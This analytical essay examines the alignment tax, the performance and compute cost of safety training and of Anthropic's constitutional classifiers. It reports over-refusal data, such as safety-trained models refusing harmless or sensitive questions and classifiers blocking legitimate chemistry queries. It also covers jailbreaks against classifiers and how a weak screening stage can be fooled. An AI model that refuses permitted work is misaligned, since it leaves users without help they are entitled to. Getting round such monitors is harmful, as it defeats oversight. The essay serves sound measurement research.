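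Lin and colleagues preferred averaging the model's parameters from before and after feedback training to OpenAI's repair, which mixed pretraining data into feedback training. In their tests, OpenAI's method did worse than averaging on common sense and translation, and better only on reading comprehension, which they measured with SQuAD and DROP, the same two tests OpenAI had used to adjust its method. That suggests OpenAI's choice of tests may have made its method look better than it was, but the comparison is not exact. Lin and colleagues used at most four times as much pretraining data as feedback data, while OpenAI had settled on a ratio of eight after seeing problems at four. They were also proposing a refined version of averaging, so they had an interest in the rival method looking weak.

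Their baseline matters even more. They measured losses from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so their results exclude any damage from that earlier training. Measured the same way, InstructGPT's worst loss would have nearly disappeared. On DROP without examples, OpenAI's imitation-only model had already fallen to 15.8, and the finished InstructGPT scored 15.2. The tax is therefore 12.3 points when measured from GPT-3 but 0.6 points when measured from the imitation-only model.

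### Can the tax be negative?

Bai and colleagues called the gains of their large models an "alignment bonus", and others have since argued that the alignment tax can be negative in general. People prefer feedback-trained models, which often match or beat raw ones on benchmarks, and the leading companies adopted the technique without any law requiring it. If making a model safer also makes it a better product, competition will lead companies to adopt the safety measure.

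The main reply is that feedback training targets both helpfulness and harm avoidance, so a gain from helpfulness training can hide a loss from harm-avoidance training. Suppose a raw model scores 60, a version trained only for helpfulness scores 75, and a version trained for both scores 72. The version trained for both has a bonus of 12 points relative to the raw model but a tax of 3 points relative to the helpful-only version.

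Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first during training, and they allowed InstructGPT to comply with harmful requests. Its popularity is good evidence that people like models that follow instructions, but it is almost no evidence of what a model loses by refusing harmful requests.

Anthropic trained its models to be both helpful and harmless, and these aims conflicted in early versions. The models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of requests for help. When they multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten in the models that predict human preferences, accuracy on helpfulness judgements fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

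Bai and colleagues found that contractors preferred the combined model's answers to those of human writers 56% of the time, compared with 51% for a model trained only to be helpful. They noted that this was somewhat inconsistent with their other rankings, and that many of the writers' questions were easy and few were adversarial.

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes two kinds of loss. A model can forget what it learned in pretraining, or its trained aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict. The early benchmark comparisons mainly detect forgetting. An economic objection to the negative tax is that even if safety training raises scores, it has a cost when the same money would have raised them further in some other way.

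The bundling objection seems right to me as a matter of measurement, though a company choosing between a raw model and a finished assistant would reasonably care about the whole bundle. Measuring how much harm avoidance alone reduces performance requires a comparison with an equally helpful model that does not refuse. Yoon and colleagues approximated this comparison in 2026.

### How honest the early figures were

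The numbers themselves do well on the five questions. Ouyang and colleagues stated the baseline for their compute figure and reported the performance regressions at every model size, including the case where their fix mostly failed. Bai and colleagues reported the performance losses in their small models, and OpenAI published exam scores that had fallen. Leike volunteered an estimate of the tax well above the one his company had announced.

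OpenAI could publish a loss more easily because it also had a remedy to present, and a larger loss makes a remedy look more impressive. That doesn't explain why the team also reported where the remedy fell short.

The summaries are more favourable than the data. The phrase "minimal performance regressions" in the InstructGPT abstract is hard to reconcile with the DROP result. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we don't have to compromise on GPT‑3's capabilities", then listed the alignment tax as a limitation later on the same page. According to a footnote, customers were using updated models trained by a slightly different method, so the benchmark scores were not exactly those of the product on sale. Bai and colleagues reported severe taxes in small models under a heading that included the words "Essentially No Cost to Performance". The quoted phrases all make the tax sound low, which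 suited companies that wanted to sell aligned models, but researchers also tend to write enthusiastic summaries of work they believe in. This is mild shading at most, since the same documents contain the figures needed to correct it.

Few independent checks were done. Lin and colleagues found evidence of the tax in small models but did not test Anthropic's largest models or GPT-4. One encouraging example of correcting a mistake comes from a related measure, TruthfulQA. An early version of Askell and colleagues' paper used a non-standard form of the test. After the test's creators pointed this out, Askell and colleagues corrected the result and thanked the creators in a footnote.

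## Academic measurements on open models

Outsiders could do little to check the early figures for GPT-4 or Anthropic's largest models, because the companies kept those models on their own servers. For commercial models, outsiders usually depend on the company for scores without safeguards. Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone with enough computing power can download one, give a copy safety training, and compare its scores with the original's. Some developers also publish the version from each stage of training, so outsiders can see at which stage a score fell.

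Most of these studies use models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the best commercial models, and apply fairly light safety training. They are better evidence of how the tax varies, and how researchers report it, than of its size in a product such as Claude or ChatGPT.

### A loss of 31 points or of 7

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety training damages reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The starting model was s1.1-32B, a version of the chat model Qwen that other researchers had given extra training in reasoning. That training had improved its answers but also made it much more likely to help with harmful requests.

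Huang and colleagues then trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other was a sample of the data that Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) published with *SafeChain*, in which a model reasons at length before giving a safe answer. AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

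| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain sample | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

The tax is 30.9 points of accuracy with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. But the SafeChain version still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions, so the two figures correspond to different amounts of safety. For each point of reduction in harmful answers, the model lost about 0.5 points of accuracy with DirectRefusal and 0.24 with SafeChain. It is unknown whether that rate would have held with more SafeChain training.

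The team repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from Qwen, using only GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, a DeepSeek model, by only 1 point, possibly because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples in a style similar to its earlier training data. SafeChain lowered the score of the other, LIMO, by 8 points and did not reduce its harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

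Researchers who name a new problem benefit from a large figure, and the largest one here comes from a dataset with unusually crude examples. However, Huang and colleagues reported the much lower SafeChain figures in the same tables.

### Losses of a few points

*Alignment Pretraining* reports a "marginal" effect on general capabilities from training on synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with these documents making up about 1% of the training text. Before any fine-tuning, the documents reduced the share of test scenarios in which the model chose the misaligned option from 45% to 9%. After identical fine-tuning, models trained without the documents averaged 49% on seven ability tests, while those trained with them averaged 45–47%, depending on when the documents were added.

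Some individual losses were larger than that average. With the documents present throughout training, the score on ARC Easy, a school science test, fell from 85% to 74%, and the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense, fell from 66% to 55%. PIQA offers two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and the model lost about two-thirds of its lead over chance. Adding the documents only late in training reduced both losses, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, then fell from 53% to 47%. The researchers describe MMLU as largely consistent, which is generous. They also disclose that they could not repeat runs to measure natural variation, since each took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so some of these changes may be noise.

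Sun and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the tax during ordinary safety training. At each step, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters to improve safety fastest. Part of that change may also damage other abilities. The researchers therefore use a few hundred general questions to estimate which directions matter for helpfulness and truthfulness, and remove that part:

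corrected step = safety gradient − its component along the ability directions

The remaining step is at right angles to those directions, so a small enough step should leave the sampled abilities roughly unchanged. Larger steps can still damage them, and the correction does not protect abilities missing from the sample.

The correction removed most of the tax on both models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average of the six ability tests was 56.9 before safety training, 51.8 after the ordinary version and 55.0 after the corrected one, so the tax fell from 5.1 points to 1.9. On Llama3.1-8B, it fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. The correction also made the first stage of training take about 60% longer.

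The abstract gives a different measure, an "average performance gain" that rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen. This is the mean percentage change over ten tests, four of which measure safety. A percentage change can be very large when the starting score is low. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the original Qwen got 3.33% right, the ordinary version 0.53% and the corrected version 3.03%. The 2.5-point difference between the last two accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which the average gain rose. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire improvement.

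Sun and colleagues reported every score and warned readers not to rely on the aggregate alone. A plain average would also have shown a good result, so they had little to gain from the inflated aggregate. It looks more like a poor choice of summary than an attempt to mislead.

### Why results range from almost nothing to tens of points

The choice of benchmark can produce most of this range without any change to the model. After ordinary two-stage safety training, Sun and colleagues' Llama lost 2 points on MMLU, which on its own would suggest a small tax. The same model lost 24 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and gained 4 on GPQA.

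The training recipe matters about as much. With the same Llama and safety data, the loss on IFEval was 10 points with the gradient correction and 50 with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters. The size of each training step may matter too. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) also trained reasoning models with five passes over 1,000 safety examples, and reported an average loss of only 1.1 points. Their learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, was a fifth of Huang and colleagues'. They also used different data, so comparing the two papers cannot show how much of the gap comes from the learning rate.

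The effect of the data is clearer. With the same model, recipe and number of examples, Huang and colleagues got results 24 points apart from the two datasets. DirectRefusal may have taught the model to stop reasoning early, but short examples are not always worse. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

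Model size has no consistent effect in these studies. Wang and colleagues found losses of 1.2, 3.0, 1.1 and 1.4 points at 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but a gain of 1.3 points at 32 billion. In Sun and colleagues' tests, ordinary safety training lowered the IFEval scores of Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points. Anthropic's early finding that large models show no alignment tax may hold for its training method, but Huang and colleagues' 31-point loss was on a model with 32 billion parameters.

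Some of the smaller differences may be chance. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points on the test and 0.7 points on an average of five tests. The 1.1-point loss in *STAR-1* equals fewer than two AIME questions per model. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. I would not read much into a difference of one or two points between safety methods unless someone had repeated the training.

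*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. "Inevitably" is too strong, because *STAR-1* reports a gain at 32 billion parameters. A claim that safety training causes no loss would be just as hard to defend.

### Withheld and lost ability

A model can score lower because it has lost an ability or because it declines to use it. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) studied this by comparing 26 models' answers to questions about public opinion in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa with large surveys. Its "safety tax" is a difference in refusal rates. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as gender equality, and 12.4% of harmless ones, a tax of 11.5 points.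 Huang and colleagues' 31-point safety tax measures something different.

The clearest evidence comes from OLMo-3 32B, whose developers published it at several stages of training. Over three stages, its refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%. The accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. If refusals count as zero, the score falls from 0.54 to 0.43. The same results can therefore show a gain of 0.07 or a loss of 0.11, depending on whether the score includes refusals.

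Steady accuracy on the remaining answers doesn't prove that the model kept its knowledge, because it might have refused the questions it was least able to answer accurately. Zahraei and colleagues therefore examined the probabilities that models assigned to the possible answers when they refused. On average, these were slightly closer to the surveys than the answers the models gave freely, at 0.718 against 0.690, which suggests the models still had the knowledge when they refused. But the result is based on 29 sensitive questions, and the difference in average accuracy did not replicate on a broader set of 222.

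They found no link between a model's size and its tax. The correlation was 0.17 across the 17 models with known sizes, but with so few models a moderate link could easily go unnoticed.

Users can sometimes recover withheld ability by rephrasing. For example, models refused less often when Zahraei and colleagues asked how an average person from the country would answer. Lost ability normally takes more training to restore. Withholding seems to have little effect on ordinary test scores, since Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, found that removing safety training did not raise average scores on general tasks. DirectRefusal may be an exception, because a model that has learned to refuse everything, or to cut its reasoning short, can fail a mathematics test without having forgotten any mathematics. Accuracy alone cannot show how much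 of the 31-point loss came from refusals or shortened reasoning.

### Safety scores that measure ability

The safety side of the comparison can mislead as well. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 benchmark results that best separates the models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on various safety benchmarks, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

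The correlation with models' general ability was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement in everyday situations, and 0.79 for MT-Bench, which tests how well answers match human preferences. Ability benchmarks averaged about 0.68, so by this measure the three safety benchmarks were hardly distinguishable from tests of ability. Other benchmarks correlated negatively with ability. For example, the correlation was −0.67 on a test of whether models repeat a user's preferred answer, which more capable models did more often.

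A developer can raise the "safety" score on a benchmark like TruthfulQA by building a more capable model, and the alignment tax will then appear negative. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a developer presents such an improvement as progress on safety, whether or not the developer means to mislead. They recommend that people who create new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with general capability.

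Their correlations compare different models, however, while the tax is a change within one model, and a pattern across models may not hold within one. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, training on human feedback raised the TruthfulQA score while reading comprehension fell. Huang and colleagues' measure of harmful answers also doesn't simply track capability, because reasoning training made their model both more capable and less safe.

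### Authors' figures against rivals' figures

To test whether researchers understate the capability loss from their own methods and overstate it for competing ones, we can compare the loss reported in a method's original paper with the loss reported in a competitor's. STAR-1 and SafeChain allow this comparison on the same models. *SAVeR²* includes STAR-1 as a competitor, and Wang and colleagues include SafeChain.

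The papers used different sets of tests, but each pair has AIME, MATH-500 and the programming test HumanEval in common. The table gives the change in average score after safety training, so a negative number is a tax.

| Method and model size | Authors, all tests | Competitor, all tests | Authors, shared tests | Competitor, shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1, 1.5 billion | −1.2 | −2.5 | −3.1 | −3.2 |
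| STAR-1, 7 billion | −3.0 | −4.0 | −3.7 | −3.9 |
| STAR-1, 14 billion | −1.4 | −4.7 | −0.7 | −5.8 |
| SafeChain, 7 billion | +4.6 | −0.7 | +6.0 | +1.2 |

The competitor's figure is worse in every row, but for the two smaller STAR-1 models, the gap nearly disappears on the shared tests. The papers reported similar effects from the training and differed mainly in which other tests they included.

For the 14-billion-parameter model, three of the five STAR-1 scores in *SAVeR²* are identical to those in Wang and colleagues' own paper, *STAR-1*. *SAVeR²* probably copied them, which is a common shortcut, and compared them with an untreated model that it had tested itself. If it did, the 5.4-point loss on MATH-500 comes from mixing two test set-ups, because the untreated model scored 94.0 in *SAVeR²* but 88.6 in *STAR-1*, where safety training did not change the score. The error favours *SAVeR²*,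 but carelessness would explain it just as well as intent.

SafeChain's apparent gain also depends on the untreated model's score. Jiang and colleagues reported that the 7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score rose from 39.0% to 63.4%, but the same untreated model scored 73.8% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 89.6% in *SAVeR²*. Jiang and colleagues used a setting that discourages repetition, which may have lowered the untreated model's programming score. Their comparison dataset, which contained no reasoning, raised the score almost as much. The gain therefore looks like recovery from a low baseline. On the two mathematics tests alone, Wang and colleagues' results were more favorable to SafeChain than Jiang and colleagues' own.

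Huang and colleagues openly contradicted the claim that SafeChain preserves reasoning, but their test was harsher than the original. They sampled only harmful requests, while 55% of the full SafeChain dataset is harmless requests, which probably help the model keep answering normally.

The figures for false refusals do agree. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on STAR-1 wrongly refused 31% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. *SAVeR²* reports 30% on the same benchmark, compared with 3% for an untreated model. This increase is much larger than the 1.1-point loss of reasoning in the *STAR-1* abstract, which does not mention refusals. Wang and colleagues discuss them later in the paper and show that adding harmless examples reduces them.

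*SAVeR²* has a similar problem. Its abstract claims better safety, fewer false refusals and no loss of reasoning. But the 7-billion-parameter model in its main results refused 48% of harmless questions across three test sets. A second version, trained with harmless examples, refused 22%, compared with 5% for the untreated model. The safety and reasoning scores in the main tables come from the first version, while the lower refusal rate comes from the second. *SAVeR²* reports refusal rates for both versions, so a careful reader can discover this. The abstract also describes the tax as effectively eliminated, although the first version's reasoning average fell by 0.7 points at this size.

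Two methods and four comparisons are too few to establish a general bias. If the comparisons were independent and equally likely to go either way, all four would favour the authors one time in 16, but they are not independent. Sun and colleagues' paper shows why more such pairs would be useful. In their tests, a competing method called STAIR lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 37 points, while ordinary safety training lowered it by 7. STAIR may really reduce the score that much, or it may have needed settings that Sun and colleagues, as competitors, had little reason to look for.

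## Anthropic's classifiers: from 23.7% extra compute to about 1%

The studies of open models mostly measured the alignment tax of safety training. Anthropic also protects its Claude models with classifiers that check conversations and block dangerous ones. It published figures on the tax from one generation of these classifiers in 2025 and from the next in 2026, with enough detail for outsiders to redo much of the arithmetic.

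*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system, which is designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other harmful requests are left to Claude's safety training. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution, and has a language model generate example conversations from it. The classifiers learn from these examples to distinguish permitted requests, such as a recipe for mustard, from forbidden ones, such as a recipe for mustard gas. One classifier checks the user's message, and another scores Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field.

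### Three versions with very different refusal rates

Sharma and colleagues reported results for three versions of the system.

| Version | Topics covered | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four weapon types | About 44% |
| Improved version | All four weapon types | About 1.74% |
| Chemical version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

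Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the prototype. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that the prototype refused impractically often. The headline figures of 0.38 points of extra refusals and 23.7% extra compute come from the chemical version, which the team tested with automated attacks. The best evidence of robustness and the lowest overhead therefore came from different systems. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its announcement of the research, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system meant to block answers to chemical-weapons questions. One participant found a universal jailbreak within the week, and Anthropic added that result to the announcement.

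The extra refusals were also more common in chemistry. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of real user conversations about chemistry, nine times the rate for general traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. A chemist who read only the headline figure would have badly underestimated the performance tax. Sharma and colleagues put the details in appendices, but mentioned in the main text that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry.

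The refusal rate depends partly on the classifiers' thresholds. The team chose the ones that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives on public test sets below fixed limits. Stricter limits would have lowered the refusal rate and let more attacks through.

### How Anthropic calculated 23.7%

The 23.7% is a ratio of prices, not a measurement of computing power. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and counted their tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. The team then priced these tokens at the rates Anthropic charged its customers. The guarded model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The classifiers ran on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, at $0.80 per million input tokens, and produced almost no output. Together they processed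 each exchange once:

overhead = (19,930 × 0.80) ÷ (19,323 × 3 + 607 × 15) = 23.8%

That matches the published figure almost exactly. The estimate depends heavily on prices, though. If Haiku had cost $1 per million tokens, the same work would have counted as a 30% overhead. The calculation also assumes efficient reuse of repeated text and an output classifier that checks each finished answer once, although the real system checks answers as they appear. Sharma and colleagues disclosed both assumptions.

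### Was the increase in refusals statistically significant?

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the 0.38-point increase "was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations". In a sample of that size, the increase equals 19 extra refusals. Whether chance could explain them depends on how often Claude refused without the classifiers and on how Anthropic made the comparison.

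Suppose first that Anthropic had compared two separate samples of 5,000 conversations. If p₁ is the refusal rate without classifiers and p₂ the rate with them, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ 5,000]

Sharma and colleagues plotted the refusal rates on a chart whose scale ends at 3%, so the rate without classifiers was probably below 2.6%. The table gives the result for several possible rates.

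| Refusal rate without classifiers | 95% interval for the increase, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.06 to 0.70 |
| 1% | −0.05 to 0.81 |
| 2% | −0.19 to 0.95 |
| 2.5% | −0.25 to 1.01 |

The interval includes zero unless Claude refused fewer than about 0.8% of conversations on its own, so by this method Anthropic's statement is probably correct. But the intervals also allow an increase of up to about one percentage point, so the lack of statistical significance is not evidence that the increase was small.

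Comparing refusals on the same conversations gives a very different answer. In their chemistry test, Sharma and colleagues collected Claude's answers, counted its refusals, and then ran the classifiers over the same exchanges to see how many more they blocked. A classifier used this way can only add refusals. If the team did the same with the 5,000 conversations, 19 changed from answered to refused and none the other way. The 95% interval for the increase would then be roughly 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points, well above zero. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur about four times in a million.

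The announcement mentions only one sample, so Anthropic probably used the same conversations for each condition. If it generated new answers for each condition, Claude's own refusals would have varied by chance, and the evidence for an increase would be weaker. Either way, a system designed to block conversations will block some, and no significance test is needed to establish that. Anthropic says it calculated the error bars with the standard formula for separate proportions, a common mistake with paired data. The mistake made the tax look smaller, but Anthropic gave the 0.38 figure in the same sentence.

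### The two-stage design

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation, which replaced the two original classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that checks each answer together with its question. The original output classifier checked Claude's answers without the questions, which left gaps that attackers could use. In tests by human attackers, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious failures per attempt, but it used 50% more compute.

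To reduce that cost, they screened all traffic with a cheap check and sent only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The idea is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, traces it to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a cheap step discarded most of the irrelevant material. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost formula:

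total cost = cost of screening everything + flagged share × cost of the second check

In an intermediate version, the screening classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the larger classifier on everything costs 1, the total is:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

Cunningham and colleagues report that screening makes up 77% of that total. Flagged exchanges had come to account for little of the compute, so the next reduction had to come from screening with less compute.

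The final version screens with a linear probe. While Claude writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The cost of screening is therefore close to zero. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is:

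0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

The published totals fit this formula. Cunningham and colleagues set the previous generation's compute at 100. On that scale the intermediate two-stage version uses 27.8, which implies that running the larger classifier on all traffic would use about 64. Multiplying 64 by 5.5% gives 3.5, the figure they report for the final system. However, they also write that updating the larger classifier alone cut compute threefold from the exchange classifier's 150, which would put it at 50 and the final system at 2.8. If this discrepancy comes from an error in the totals, they overstate the final system's compute.

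### Spending on the few risky actions

The formula also suggests that safety methods that use a lot of compute could be worth researching even if nobody would use them on every action. Leike's concern about competitive markets also applies to these methods, but it assumes that developers run them on every action. If a check uses 100 times as much compute as the action it examines, but only one action in 1,000 needs it, the average overhead is 10%. At one action in 10,000, it is 1%. Companies already apply strict controls selectively, for example by letting only a few trusted employees make payments from the bank account.

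The argument depends on a screening step that is accurate and uses little compute. Actions it misses never get the more compute-intensive check, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker only has to fool the weaker system. The share of risky actions can also grow. If the probe flagged 20% of traffic instead of 5.5%, the final system would use nearly four times as much compute. Some harm may also come from a long series of steps that each look harmless, leaving no single action to select for closer checking.

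Concentrating the extra compute in certain exchanges may also concentrate the inconvenience there. Exchanges about biology and chemistry are more likely to set off the probe, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than their classifiers did.

### What "40 times cheaper" compares

The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction in computational cost "compared to our baseline exchange classifier". That classifier was an intermediate design that used more compute than the system Anthropic had described in 2025, so the reduction relative to the 2025 system is smaller than 40-fold.

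| Final system compared with | Arithmetic | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 150 ÷ 3.5 | 43 times |
| Previous generation | 100 ÷ 3.5 | 29 times |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 27.8 ÷ 3.5 | 8 times |

The 29-fold figure is the better measure of how much less extra compute the classifiers needed from one generation to the next. Cunningham and colleagues stated their baseline and printed all the numbers needed for this table. They left their largest multiple, a 100-fold saving in a separate test on weapons-related exchanges, out of the abstract. The 40-fold comparison is also defensible, since the exchange classifier was closer to the final system in strength.

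Other writers have already repeated the 40-fold reduction without specifying what it is measured against. The United Nations University page *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* lists it as an improvement on "previous Constitutional Classifiers", which most readers would take to mean the 2025 system.

### Why the old refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.073%

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the 2026 system, reports that the refusal rate fell to 0.05%, "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system". The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is 87%, but the comparison table in the 2026 paper gives different rates.

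| System | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 0.036% |
| Final system | 0.050% |

By these figures the refusal rate fell by 32%, not 87%, and the final system refuses more often than either intermediate design.

The 0.073% comes from a newer implementation of the old design, with thresholds that were probably set to allow far fewer false positives. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues allowed up to 0.5 points of extra refusals on the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and up to 5% on single questions. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. The newer version also covered all four weapon types, which should have raised refusals, so either the thresholds more than offset that increase or something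 else changed.

The base may have changed between the two figures. The 0.38% is a share of conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues describe their rates as shares of queries, and a conversation usually contains several queries. If blocks occur at random and a conversation has five queries, a rate of 0.073% per query becomes 0.36% per conversation, which would account for nearly the whole difference. Anthropic has not published the number of queries per conversation, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 87% drop is real.

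The announcement also simplifies the test behind the 0.05% figure. It describes "one month of deployment", but the paper calls it a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system processes live traffic without affecting users. The announcement also presents the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes all refused queries. If some of those were harmful, the true false positive rate is lower, and the announcement makes Anthropic's system look worse than it is.

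Anthropic's description of the 0.38 changed as well. In 2025, when the system was new, the company called the increase not statistically significant, and Sharma and colleagues wrote that the classifiers "maintain deployment viability". In 2026, when presenting a replacement, Anthropic listed the same 0.38 as a drawback that frustrated users, and Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the old costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Anthropic's standards may have risen for honest reasons after a year of experience, but the change is also what one would expect from a publisher that frames its figures to suit each announcement.

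### What "about 1%" is a percentage of

The simplest route to the 1% is to take 3.5% of the original overhead:

3.5% × 23.7% = 0.8%

This is only approximate, because the two papers seem to count compute differently. In the 2025 calculation, answers made up 3% of the tokens, so checking them with a larger classifier could have added only about 3% to the total compute. In 2026, that same change made the exchange classifier use 50% more compute. The later figures may include the compute used to check answers repeatedly as they appear, which the earlier calculation left out.

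The overhead percentage also depends on which model the classifiers guard. Anthropic states the overhead as roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", but the 0.05% refusal rate comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 4.5, so any given classifier adds a smaller percentage to its cost. Repeating the 2025 calculation from list prices for the new system, with the same conversation lengths, gives about 1.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3% for Opus 4. Anthropic chose the model that gives the lower percentage, but its estimate for that model is higher than the 0.3% calculated from list prices. All three estimates are far below 23.7%, so the large reduction is real even if its exact size is uncertain.

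### Costs left out, and outside checks

None of these percentages includes the development tax. The 2025 paper has about 40 authors and the 2026 paper about 30, although many of them probably worked on it only part of the time. Anthropic also had to generate training data, train many trial classifiers and pay people to attack them. It paid these attackers $95,000 in the first programme and $55,000 after the public demonstration, which is little compared with the salaries of a research team.

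Running the system takes more than compute. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic suggested watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigating them. That requires staff, and the company has to keep some conversations long enough to review them, which reduces users' privacy. The two-stage design can also delay answers to flagged requests.

The 2026 figures apply only to the four types of weapon, so they are a poor guide to how much extra compute is needed for the broader classifiers that Anthropic later put on Claude Fable 5. They also cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring its models, because that percentage has a different base.

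Both papers thank the UK's AI Security Institute, among others, for testing the classifiers by attacking versions of the system. But nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a measurement of the compute overhead on Claude, and the company has withheld some of the details needed to check it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wrote that they could not report the actual costs of their methods "for commercial reasons" and used illustrative values instead.

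Tests of similar methods on open models make a low overhead plausible. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that separate safety classifiers took 50 to 90 milliseconds per request, while a probe added about 4 milliseconds to the model's existing work. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a relatively compute-heavy probe was still more than twice as fast as a set-up with the smallest separate classifier tested, and used 1 GB less memory. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 simple monitors at once on a model with 9 billion parameters and kept 97–98% of its normal speed. These results support the claim that probes add little compute, but they cannot confirm that 5.5% of traffic goes on to the larger classifier. That traffic accounts for nearly all of the final system's extra compute, and only Anthropic can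 measure it.

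## Claude Fable 5: safeguards said to trigger in under 5% of sessions

The classifiers that Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answers instead of Fable. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions".

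### Stricter than ideal

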